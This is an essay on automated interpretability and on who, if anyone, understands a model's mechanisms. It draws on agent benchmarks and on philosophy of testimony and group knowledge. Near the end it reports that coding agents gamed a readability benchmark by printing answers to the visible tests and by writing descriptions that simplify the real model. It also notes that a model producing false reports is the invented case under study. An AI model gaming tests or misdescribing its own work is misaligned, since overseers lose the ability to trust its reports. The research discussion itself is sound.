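The agent studied one part at a time. It started with results from standard experiments on ten prompts, proposed three to five hypotheses, and chose further experiments to tell them apart. It could see where a head attended, swap activations between prompts, read off which next word a layer's activations already favoured, and write new prompts. When it was satisfied, it wrote a short description of the part and the main evidence for it. Claude then grouped the parts by function. Over three runs on each circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each part.

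To score the descriptions, GPT-5 matched each one to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent got credit if GPT-5 picked the description of the group in which the original researchers had placed the part. This test is lenient when a circuit has few groups. The war-dates circuit has only two, so random matching would be right about half the time.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in one pass, with no follow-up. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-pass version, so the agent's thousands of extra experiments seemed to have helped very little.

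The problem may be the score, which covers only the final description. In examples from Haklay and colleagues, the agent ran sensible tests that a one-pass system cannot run. To see whether a head's behaviour depended on names or on grammatical roles, it changed the verb in the indirect-object sentences, made both people act, and replaced the people with a company and its client. A description that had passed these tests scored the same as a lucky first guess.

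Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. Claude, like GPT-5, could recite the indirect-object circuit without running anything, down to the head numbers. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task while it worked, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. It didn't claim to know the published findings for the box-tracking task, but it could guess a very similar algorithm from the prompts alone.

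Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from evidence by spoiling the experimental results. They mixed each real result with a scrambled copy of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

If Claude were only reciting from memory, its score should stay the same as α rises. The score hardly changed until α reached about 0.7 and then fell sharply, so Claude was using the evidence. Below 0.7, Claude may have been filling in from memory, or the pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

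### The published explanations were incomplete too

The published account of the indirect-object circuit in Pythia calls one head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases, so anyone who relied on the label to predict the head's main target would have been wrong more often than right. An agent that reported the head's behaviour accurately would have lost marks for it. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also didn't consistently match their published descriptions.

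The people who built the discovery methods had already warned that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for testing them. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against such circuits, but they thought the circuits probably included edges that didn't belong and left out others that mattered more. The indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges at their level of detail, and its discoverers listed several things about it that they didn't understand. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Syed and colleagues add that a method can't be checked against human findings for behaviours that people haven't worked out yet, and those are the behaviours for which automation would be most useful.

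So an agent that does nearly as well as the published explanation has not necessarily come close to full understanding, because nobody had that. The people who worked out these circuits could answer some what-if questions about them and not others. This weakens the case against the agents, since the human standard they miss is lower than it looks, but also the case for them, since matching an incomplete account is a smaller achievement. In the invented case, the chair should compare her position with that of a careful research team of a few years ago, rather than that of an imaginary expert who understands the whole model. The team would also have had gaps in its understanding, but could usually have told her where they were.

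### Checking a grouping by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues looked for a test that needs no human explanation. Their idea is that if two heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the network. An attention head has one set of parameters that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes there. The researchers exchanged each set separately between two heads, measured how much the network's predictions changed, and averaged:

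distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_where + √JSD_what)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They did this for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts.

They then asked whether heads in the same group were close together. The silhouette score compares a head's average distance a to the others in its group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

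s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head that is 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other group scores 0.75. A head in the wrong group scores below zero. The table gives the averages for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
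| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The published groups score higher than random ones in every case, which suggests that the measure picks up something real. But they are loose groups by this standard, and for coloured objects they score barely above zero. The agent's best run beat the published grouping on three circuits, though picking the best of fifteen groupings inflates its score. The measure also ignores the descriptions, so swapping those of two groups would leave the score unchanged even though both would then be wrong. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

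### Circuits whose workings are known

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made from short programs. A compiler turned each program into a network, and further training made the network's parameters more like those of an ordinary network while keeping the same circuit. The researchers could therefore look up what each of the 163 parts was supposed to do. They left out two networks for the indirect-object task because an agent might remember the answer.

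One of the programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given c, x, a, it returns 0, ½, ⅓. The MLP block in the first layer detects whether a letter is an "x", and a head in the second layer does the averaging. The agent gets five input-output examples and the list of parts. It has to put each part into one of five categories, describe what the part does, and say what the whole network computes.

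The agent, called HyVE, works on each part in a loop:

1. It plans an observation, writes the code for it, and summarises the result.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It plans an intervention that should support or refute the hypothesis, writes the code, and makes a decision. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, it returns to the second step.

It can try three hypotheses for each part. If none succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

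Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the written answers, and the lower score counted because Khan and colleagues thought that crediting a false claim about a mechanism was worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. Both judges were also among the models being tested, and the rule limits the advantage a model might get from marking its own work. Two people scored a sample of 17 parts without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed closely with each other, and the models' scores agreed substantially with theirs (a Cohen's κ of 0.76 for descriptions of parts and 0.80 for descriptions of tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement).

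| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions of parts (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly described | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The best results, 79% on categories and 83% on tasks, are less impressive than they look. Nearly half of the parts (72 of 163) belong to one category, so always choosing it would score 44%. The descriptions of individual parts, which come closest to explaining the mechanism, scored 0.59 at best. Agents could often tell what a network computed without being able to explain accurately how it did so.

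The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but mostly went wrong when testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, whereas Claude's usually ran.

In one example, an agent studying a network that labels words as spam proposed that an MLP block recognises spam by combining information from earlier words. Its test was to disturb the block and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the block matters, but not that it combines information, and in fact the block only recognises individual words. The interventions that Tomas repeats in the invented case have the same weakness.

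Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, on 31 of the networks with the same underlying model but without the imposed loop. It described the tasks correctly as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. Those four answers, however accurate, contain no findings about the network's insides. Karim's job in the invented case is important because, by going through the agent's record, he can tell which statements in the write-up rest on an intervention and which the agent could have guessed. He can do this without understanding how the model produces false reports.

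### A circuit from a real model

The 84 networks are much smaller and tidier than a commercial model, so Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Other researchers had published the circuit after the reported end of the models' training data, so the models are less likely to have memorised it. Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to work out reference descriptions for its ten parts. Some parts look important because one can read the answer off their activations, but removing them makes little difference.

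Three people rated the agents' descriptions of ten parts of one circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done best at describing tasks on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated signs of the answer in a part's activations as proof that the part helped produce the answer. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a good score on networks with known workings doesn't guarantee good explanations of a real network. Claude also explained the redundant parts, and Khan and colleagues suggest that agents could check published circuits for mechanisms that people had missed. They want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

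### Searching among features, and finding new mechanisms

The agent in the invented case had to choose its features from a million before explaining anything. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a similar job. Each agent got a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent could write its own test texts, including misleading ones such as an English passage about Portuguese, and see which features responded.

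The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, compared with 98.9 for features that people had picked out or curated on Neuronpedia. The researchers also added each feature's direction to the model's activations and measured how far the output moved towards the concept. On this test, the best agent scored 31.5 and the human choices 57.8. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, because the program tuned the strength of the intervention on a few prompts for the agents' features but used a preset strength for the human choices. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements. A feature can track a behaviour well and still have little control over it, so a label that fits the false reports would be a poor reason to include a feature among the twelve.

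In these studies, people already had an answer to check the agent's work against. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for mechanisms nobody has described. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies, another runs the experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth sends weak work back for revision after a separate review by GPT-5.4. People set the objective and can step in during the process. To test how reliably the system runs experiments, the researchers had it reproduce 16 published papers, with human experts and Claude Opus 5 as judges. This test has some of the drawbacks of any comparison with published work.

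Its findings include a handful of attention heads in Pythia-1B that deal with beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Disabling one head cut the model's accuracy on questions like what James believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on where the final really is, asked in the same context, stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%.

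These are good answers to what-if questions, and the two interventions support each other. But there is no earlier human account of these heads to compare these answers with. To judge whether the explanation is right, a reader has to go through the experiments or trust the agents that checked them.

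## Whether the human reader or the explaining model understands alone

The simplest answer in the invented case is that only one party understands the model. That could be the chair of the release committee, once she has read the safety report, or the agent that picked out the twelve features, whether or not anyone reads what it wrote. The two answers are connected, because what a reader can learn from a report may depend on what its writer understood.

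### Knowing through someone else's reasons

The chair has not seen any of the experiments, and most people have not seen the evidence for most of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he held without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose A, an expert, has evidence for a claim, and B, a layperson, has good reasons to believe that A has it, such as the research A has done. Then B has good reasons to believe the claim. B is epistemically dependent on A, because B relies on A's reasons without having them, and often without being able to check them.

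B's reasons are unusual because they are about A, not the claim. Hardwig points out that the case for the claim does not get stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it. A chain of people trusting one another also has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig defends B's reliance on A even in the extreme case where B has not done the research, could never learn to do it, and can neither judge nor understand A's evidence. If beliefs like B's were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, since nobody can keep up with all of it. It follows that a rational layperson should usually not make up his own mind where there are experts. B may raise an objection, but only someone with A's expertise can tell whether it is any good. Consulting a second expert about A only adds another person B must rely on. B can still ask whether A is lying,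 has an interest in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks these questions matter more when laypeople ask them, because fellow experts can test A's arguments directly.

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analysed the photographs. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, no one knew this one. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", through other people, or the whole team is the knower.

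The chair's chain ends in different places for different claims. Tomas repeated some of the interventions, so a person has evidence that suppressing the twelve features stops the false reports. Ines has some evidence about the labels. But no person has evidence about how the twelve features together produce a false report, so there the chain ends with the agent. Hardwig wrote about people, whose research and good faith B can ask about. If a program can't have reasons, the chair has to treat the agent as an instrument and would need a record of how often it has been right. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested had a poor record at describing the individual parts of a network. Agreement on the committee would not help, since members who have read the same report depend on the same evidence.

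Even if the chair knows what the report claims, she may not understand it. Hardwig imagines a physicist with unsurpassed credentials telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle, and wonders whether he could then know this without any idea what a quark is. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable results of accepting epistemic dependence uncritically.

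### Whether understanding can pass from one person to another

Many philosophers think the gap between being told an explanation and understanding it is unavoidable. Linda Zagzebski holds that one person cannot give another understanding except indirectly, as when a good teacher recreates the conditions in which a student may reach it. Duncan Pritchard imagines telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why it burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

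Alison Hills treats understanding as a kind of cognitive control and describes what the boy is missing. On her account, someone who understands why something is so can do six things. The table applies them to the chair, assuming she has learned from the safety report that the false reports depend on the twelve features.

| Ability | In the invented case | Can the chair do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the report's account of the twelve features | Yes |
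| Give the explanation in her own words | Tell the committee that the false reports depend on these features | Yes |
| Infer the result from the cause | Expect a false report on hearing that the features are strongly active | Yes |
| Infer the result in a similar case | Say what the model will do if the customer asks to see the work | No |
| Name the cause, given the result | Name the twelve features on hearing of a false report | Yes |
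| Name the cause of a similar result | Say whether the same features are at work when the model invents the contents of a file | No |

The chair could manage four of the six by memorising a sentence. The other two are what-if questions, which would leave her stuck. Hills asks only about similar cases and doesn't specify how similar they must be. The chair could reasonably expect the same behaviour if a customer made the same request in slightly different words, but she could have expected that after watching a few trials, without a report about features.

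Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, argues that understanding can pass directly from speaker to hearer, at least when the matter is easy to understand. He says this could happen even if, as some philosophers claim, understanding does not require truth, because testimony passes on both knowledge, which requires truth, and belief, which doesn't. If understanding also survives kinds of luck that would spoil knowledge, as some claim, it should be easier to pass on. For Boyd, the serious obstacle is that the hearer has to do the grasping herself.

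Boyd replies that sometimes the hearer does her part simply by taking in the words. Almost anyone can easily understand how a pencil works, but some things are easy only for a particular person, given what she already knows. A boxer who understands how to beat right-handed opponents can come to understand how to beat a left-hander by applying her skills to new information. Boyd leaves open whether difficult understanding can be passed on in this way. Federica Malfatti has also criticised the arguments against passing understanding on, but Gilbertson (2020) replies in *Understanding by Testimony* that she offers no positive argument that it happens, only a notion of transmission broad enough to allow it.

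On Boyd's view, Tomas and the chair could learn different things from the same page. Suppose they both read that suppressing any one of the twelve features changes little, while suppressing all of them stops the false reports. The chair would learn only those two facts, but Tomas would also infer that some of the features do the same job and wonder whether features outside the twelve could do it too.

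But no background would let Tomas work out the mechanism from the report's twelve feature labels, because they contain no information about how one feature affects another. He would have to run experiments or find relevant ones in the agent's record.

Boyd assumes that a speaker must at least have understanding to pass it on. If so, a reader like the chair, whose only source is an agent, can't acquire understanding by testimony if the agent has none. But Boyd also mentions Jennifer Lackey's view that hearers gain knowledge from a speaker's words, whatever the speaker's own state of mind. If she is right, he sees no reason why they couldn't gain understanding that way too. An agent's write-up could then give the chair understanding that the agent lacks, provided the text contains the relevant connections.

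It also matters whether the reader can ask questions. Boyd's later *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperation can be a source of moral understanding. If the same holds outside ethics, the chair would understand more by questioning Tomas for an hour than by reading the report twice.

### Feeling that one understands because somebody does

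Two sets of experiments are relevant to how people would judge the chair and how she might judge herself. *Depth and Deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2016) reports four experiments on when people say that someone understands something rather than merely knows it. When a person had very little explanatory information, participants were more reluctant to say that the person "understands" than that the person "knows". This tendency was correlated with participants' willingness to defer to potential experts. Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that people use the word "understands" partly to identify those worth listening to on a whole subject.

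By that standard, people would probably say that the chair knows which features matter but doesn't understand the false reports. The finding also suggests being careful about saying that software understands something. If someone says that an interpretability agent understands neural networks, listeners may take this as recommending it as an authority on them, well beyond the question it has just answered.

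Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, asked people to rate their own understanding of unfamiliar natural phenomena. Some read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, and others read that scientists had not yet explained it. Neither group received an explanation. Across four experiments, people rated their own understanding higher when they had read that scientists understood the phenomenon. In the second experiment, the effect disappeared when people read that the explanation existed but was secret. Sloman and Rabb think that people fail to separate what they know from what others around them know, as long as they could in principle access that knowledge.

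The chair has the same access to an explanation that raised participants' ratings of their own understanding. The feature dictionary is on the company's servers, the agent is available, and four researchers work down the corridor. She could feel that she understands the model because she can get an explanation, without having taken in any of it. But the ratings did not test what participants could do, and the experts were human scientists. People may react differently when the expert is a machine.

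### The case against the explaining model

The company used at least two explaining models. The one that wrote the labels processed each feature in a separate prompt, so it never had two of the twelve features together and could not have understood how they depend on one another. It is more plausible that the agent that ran the experiments understood this.

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that no current or near-future algorithm understands anything in the sense he is interested in. Pragmatic understanding is the sort shown in doing something well, such as playing the piano or preparing laboratory samples. An agent has it with respect to a system, Stuart says, if and only if two conditions hold:

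- the agent has the skills to manipulate the system robustly and successfully to achieve its goals
- the agent is responsible, in the sense of deserving praise, for having gained those skills.

People learn skills by practice and can control how they use them, unlike mere abilities. Someone with good eyesight can see everything in an X-ray that a radiologist can, but the radiologist has learned to scan the image, classify what it shows and judge whether something is a tumour. Sharper eyesight or access to more information doesn't by itself give anyone more understanding.

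Stuart argues that responsibility requires awareness of the consequences of one's actions and control over them. In his view, AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has no awareness of what a protein is. It is a set of rules that a computer carries out, with no purposes or intentions of its own. Stuart concludes that it has remarkable abilities but no skills. He also argues that understanding why something happens requires grasping an explanation, which in science is itself a skill, so an algorithm without skills can't have that understanding.

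The argument depends heavily on the claim that algorithms can't be responsible. Stuart says he follows the majority of philosophers of AI on this claim and doesn't defend it. The works he cites for it date from 2007 to 2020, before language models could plan and run experiments. He also writes that skills "cannot be programmed", which fits a trained network badly, because the agent in the invented case learned through training to choose one intervention over another. Stuart could answer that training is more like the evolution of the eye than like a pianist's practice, because the network doesn't set out to learn anything. His argument would then depend entirely on intention. HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, drops a hypothesis when the evidence refutes it and tries another. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it does so for a reason, in Stuart's sense.

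The link with praise is also questionable. Imagine a person with an innate gift for seeing how networks work, who never had to practise. She would deserve no praise for it, so by Stuart's definition she would have an ability and not a skill. But if she could correctly answer every question the chair asked her, it would be strange to say that she didn't understand the network. Stuart replies to those who think abilities are enough that calculators and telescopes would then qualify, since their abilities far exceed ours. But an account that requires correct answers to a wide range of new what-if questions can exclude telescopes, which can't answer such questions, without mentioning praise. Stuart seems to have described what a scientist needs to deserve credit for understanding, which may be more than she needs to understand.

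He still thinks such programs can help people understand. A person who learns to use one well gains skills, and with them pragmatic understanding, first of the tool and then of whatever she uses it on. He would also call a program a collaborator in a limited sense, because its contributions can be relevant and hard to replace even though it shows little leadership or effort. Tomas could therefore understand the company's model better by working with the agent, even if the agent understands nothing.

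### The case for it

Some scientists expect that machines will eventually be able to understand. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics. They say scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they would want to know how it reached its predictions. Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which computers can help: as a microscope that reveals what people could not otherwise observe, as a source of inspiration, or as an agent of understanding that reaches new insight itself. In 2022 they thought no such agent existed. They propose to test a candidate by having it teach a human student, whom a referee then questions. An agent whose explanations no person could follow would fail this test, however accurate its predictions.

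Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt (2024) propose a scale for measuring understanding in both humans and machines. As Stuart reports it, an agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that it has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence, and can draw a broad range of correct conclusions about what would happen under other conditions. Stuart objects that nobody can judge the quality of a machine's representation from its behaviour. But the third requirement, which the chair cares about most, concerns behaviour.

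Much of this disagreement is about which account of understanding to use, and the verdict on the interpretability agent depends on that choice. Chen and colleagues sort the accounts into two main families, model-based and ability-based. On model-based accounts, a system understands something if it has the right internal representation of it. On ability-based accounts, understanding depends on what the system can do. Either kind may add conditions, for instance that the system got its model or ability from contact with the thing itself, or that it has certain conscious experiences. Stuart's account is ability-based, with a demanding condition on how the ability came about.

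If understanding is judged by ability, the evidence is mixed. The Mechanist system answered some what-if questions about beliefs well, but the agents that Khan and colleagues tested were better at describing what a network did than how it did it. Chen and colleagues warn against inferring a general ability from success on one set of tests. Gemini's results support their warning, since it did poorly when it moved from small networks to a real model's circuit.

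On a model-based account, understanding depends on an agent's internal model, so judging whether an agent understands requires looking inside it. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map contained impossible streets. An explaining model could likewise give good answers about a network while representing it wrongly. To find out, researchers would have to interpret the explaining model, and they would then face the same question about it as about the first network.

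Requiring that understanding come from contact with the network would rule out some correct answers. Claude Code sometimes worked out what a small network did without loading it, and GPT-5 can recite GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit from texts about it. Perhaps GPT-5 has second-hand contact with GPT-2 small, like a student with a good textbook, but Claude Code had no contact with the network in those runs. There is no accepted way to measure conscious experience, so requiring it would leave the question open.

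Unlike a human researcher, the agent also loses what it worked out about the twelve features when the run ends, unless someone has given it a lasting memory. Only the write-up and the record of experiments remain. A new run of the same model could read both and would probably learn more from them than the chair would, but it would be another reader. The most we can reasonably say is that the agent may have partly understood the false reports while it was working. If it did, nobody has shown how much it understood.

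### Explanations for machines to read

Most research on automated interpretability assumes that a person will read the result. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*. They work with models that predict a number from the columns of a table, such as a house's price from its size and age, rather than with neural networks like GPT-2. Statisticians have long built such models for people to read, including short equations and small decision trees. Singh and colleagues had coding agents design new ones for other agents to read.

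They needed a way to score readability without people. A program fits a model to artificial data and prints the model as text. A language model receives only that text and has to answer a question about how the model behaves. In their example, the printed model is

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and one question is what it predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other two are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. There are 200 tests of this general sort. Some ask which columns matter, others how the prediction responds to a change, and others which input would give a certain output. The score is the share of tests the language model passes. The tests are close to the what-if test of understanding, but the one taking them is a machine.

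In the example, the language model answered three of four questions correctly but failed the one that required working backwards from a prediction to an input. A person could do that by subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 2.98. So a text can be clear to a person even when a language model can't answer every question about it.

The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly revised their designs to improve both the readability score and the accuracy of predictions on 65 datasets. Singh and colleagues kept 157 of the 200 tests hidden during the search. Before the search, no model was both accurate and readable. TabPFN, a strong existing predictor, had an average rank of 0.16 (0 is best and 1 is worst), but the language model passed only 17% of the hidden tests when reading TabPFN's printed text. It passed 69% with ordinary linear regression, which predicted far less accurately. HingeEBM,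 one of the new designs, reached a rank of 0.19 and a pass rate of 71%.

Some designs printed answers to the 43 tests that the coding agents could see, and they did much worse on the hidden tests. A less obvious problem affects the designs that didn't do this. In eight of the ten that Singh and colleagues looked at closely, the agent had worked on the printed description separately from the model. HingeEBM prints a single slope for each column but makes its predictions with a more complicated function. The description is accurate enough to pass most of the tests, but it represents a simplified version of the model. People who read labelled features from a sparse autoencoder have a similar problem.

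Singh and colleagues gave ten of the new designs to four data-analysis agents, which answered questions about 13 real datasets. GPT-4o graded the answers against analyses by human experts. The agents' average scores rose by 8% to 73%, with the strongest agent gaining least. Pointing the agents to existing packages of readable models made much less difference, so the gain didn't come just from telling them to use a particular package.

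Nobody has tested whether people can also read these models. The scores changed little when GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 took the tests instead of GPT-4o, but that only shows that the same texts are easy for different language models. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their measure tracks human readability. They suggest running studies with people, and add that language models might one day simulate the participants. Giving the 200 tests to human readers would be more informative and not very hard.

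Suppose only machines could follow such explanations, and the agent in the invented case had written one about the twelve features. People would still gain something, because Tomas could ask a machine reader what the company's model will do when the customer asks to see the work, then run the model to check the answer without following the explanation himself. After a few hundred such checks, the chair would have the record of reliability she needs to treat the agent as a good instrument, at least for questions like those Tomas had tried.

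She could not go beyond those questions herself, and she would have trouble knowing which ones to ask. She would think to ask whether other features might take over from the twelve only if she knew that networks sometimes work that way. People know this about GPT-2 small because researchers took one of its circuits apart by hand. An agent could suggest questions, but she would then depend on it for both the questions and the answers.

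## Whether a research group can understand what no member does

None of the four researchers in the invented case can explain how the twelve features produce a false report, but perhaps the four together understand it. Hardwig similarly suggested that a team of physicists might know something as a group. Philosophers have since written much more about what groups believe and know than about what they understand.

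On the deflationary account in Kallestrup's *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (2025), a group knows something if and only if at least most of its members know it. On an inflationary account, a group can know things its members don't. Ordinary speech doesn't settle which is right. "The panel knows the employment law" seems to mean that most of the panel knows it, but a university can know that it faces a deficit when only its senior managers do. Kallestrup therefore amends the deflationary account so that only enough of the members with authority to decide need to know. By that standard, the company knows that suppressing the twelve features stops the false reports, because Tomas has repeated the experiment and told the committee the result. It doesn't know how the features produce the reports, because nobody there does.

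### What a committee can believe

Margaret Gilbert argues that a group can believe something that none of its members believes. One of her examples is an appointment committee that settles on a candidate who was nobody's favourite. For Gilbert, a committee believes something if every member has shown readiness to let it stand as the committee's belief. The members are then jointly committed to it, and Delarivière (2020) notes in *Collective Understanding* that anyone who breaks the commitment can expect a rebuke. In this sense, the release committee could believe that the model is safe even if every member privately doubted it.

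This explains how a company can have an official view, but not how it can have good reasons for one. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Jennifer Lackey objects to accounts on which a group has only the reasons its members jointly accept. In her example, everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and thinks it gives the company a reason to print warnings, but because of the money at stake, nobody will accept it as the company's reason. On the joint-acceptance account, the company then has no such reason. If the only evidence it accepts is a few small studies whose subjects happened to stay healthy, it may even be justified in believing that smoking is harmless. Lackey calls this absurd. Similarly, if Ruth found that the sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity poorly on the conversations that contain false reports, the committee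 couldn't make her finding irrelevant by agreeing to leave it out.

Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, defends a narrower case, in which fixed rules determine what evidence a group may use. A jury hears strong evidence that a driver is guilty. Every juror has also heard, from a source that is usually reliable but wrong this time, that the driver was at home. The judge tells them to ignore this hearsay. Kallestrup concludes that the jury knows the driver is guilty although no juror does, since each juror has a reason for doubt that the jury doesn't have. Lackey replies that the rule against hearsay is a legal one and has nothing to do with whether a belief is well founded. Kallestrup answers that a court can know things only by its own rules, and cites arguments that admitting hearsay makes criminal courts less accurate.

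The last point seems stronger to me. A rule that the release committee consider only written results would keep out rumours, but also Karim's unease about a part of the record that he had no time to write up. The rule would improve the committee's judgment only if what it excluded was usually misleading.

Adding up the members' beliefs doesn't always show what a group believes either. Lackey imagines 99 prison guards who know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good reason to believe that Alan alone is planning one, another third that Bart alone is, and the rest that Chris alone is. All 99 believe that somebody is planning an escape. But for each inmate, 66 guards believe that he isn't. If the group believes whatever most of its members believe, it believes that somebody is planning an escape and also that none of the three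 is.

Lackey's view lies between the two camps. She suggests that a group's belief is justified if enough of its decision-making members are justified in holding it and their combined grounds are coherent. The researchers could meet this standard for the claim that the false reports depend on the twelve features, but not for any claim about the mechanism, since no member has grounds for one.

### Dividing the work

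Some groups seem to know things that their members have never considered. The standard case is Edwin Hutchins's study of a crew navigating a ship into port. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, think that the crew can know the ship's speed and heading although each sailor does only one small task. Since nobody has considered the claim, nobody can have agreed to accept it, so accounts like Gilbert's seem not to cover the case. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, doubts that the crew needs to be a knower over and above the sailors. He argues that saying a group solved a problem implies only that several agents brought about the solution.

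Alexander Bird gives an example in which a physicist shows that p is true and a mathematician proves that if p is true then so is q. They write the last step, which concludes q, in advance, and an assistant publishes the paper if and only if both results arrive. The physicist and the mathematician don't otherwise talk to each other, so when the paper comes out neither knows that q has been proved. Kallestrup agrees with Bird that the team knows q. Lackey asks how a team could act on knowledge that no member has, given that teams act only through their members. Kallestrup answers that each member acts on his own part of the knowledge, following a plan they made together.

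The company's four researchers resemble this team, except that nobody has written their last step. Ines's findings about the labels and Tomas's about the interventions don't together form an explanation, so using logic alone to combine what the four know produces only a list of findings. The group may know this list even though no member does, but it falls far short of explaining the mechanism.

Bird also thinks that a whole scientific community can know things. He imagines that a Dr N publishes a discovery in a neglected field, and that he, his referees and his few readers then die or forget about it. Years later, a Professor O finds the paper through an index and makes it famous. Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along, because it was available to anyone who needed it. Lackey replies that in the meantime scientists were only in a position to know it. Kallestrup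 agrees, and adds that if the library had burned down, the supposed knowledge would have vanished without any scientist changing. Hiller and Randall, in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, accept Bird's general point that group knowledge need not depend on what is in the members' minds. They think it depends on whether the group has a suitable structure in working order.

The company has a million labels, and its staff have probably read a few hundred. On Bird's view, the company knows whatever the correct labels record, while on Lackey's it could find out. Lackey's description is more useful to the chair, because a correct label can't affect the chair's decision if nobody has looked it up. Sloman and Rabb's experiments also suggest that people already tend to mistake access to an explanation for understanding, and Bird's way of speaking would make that mistake easier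 to make.

### A proof that nobody has in full

Mathematics also has an example of understanding spread over many people. A mathematical group is a structure that describes symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. A theorem lists every finite simple group. According to Kallestrup, mathematicians finished its proof in 2004, and it runs to thousands of pages. He discusses a paper on the theorem by Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, who argue that no single mathematician understood every detail, and that those who contributed sub-proofs didn't know how all of them fitted together. They still credit the community with knowing the proof, in a sense that includes understanding it and being able to carry out its steps. They call this knowledge cumulative, meaning that the members have it between them because each knows some part.

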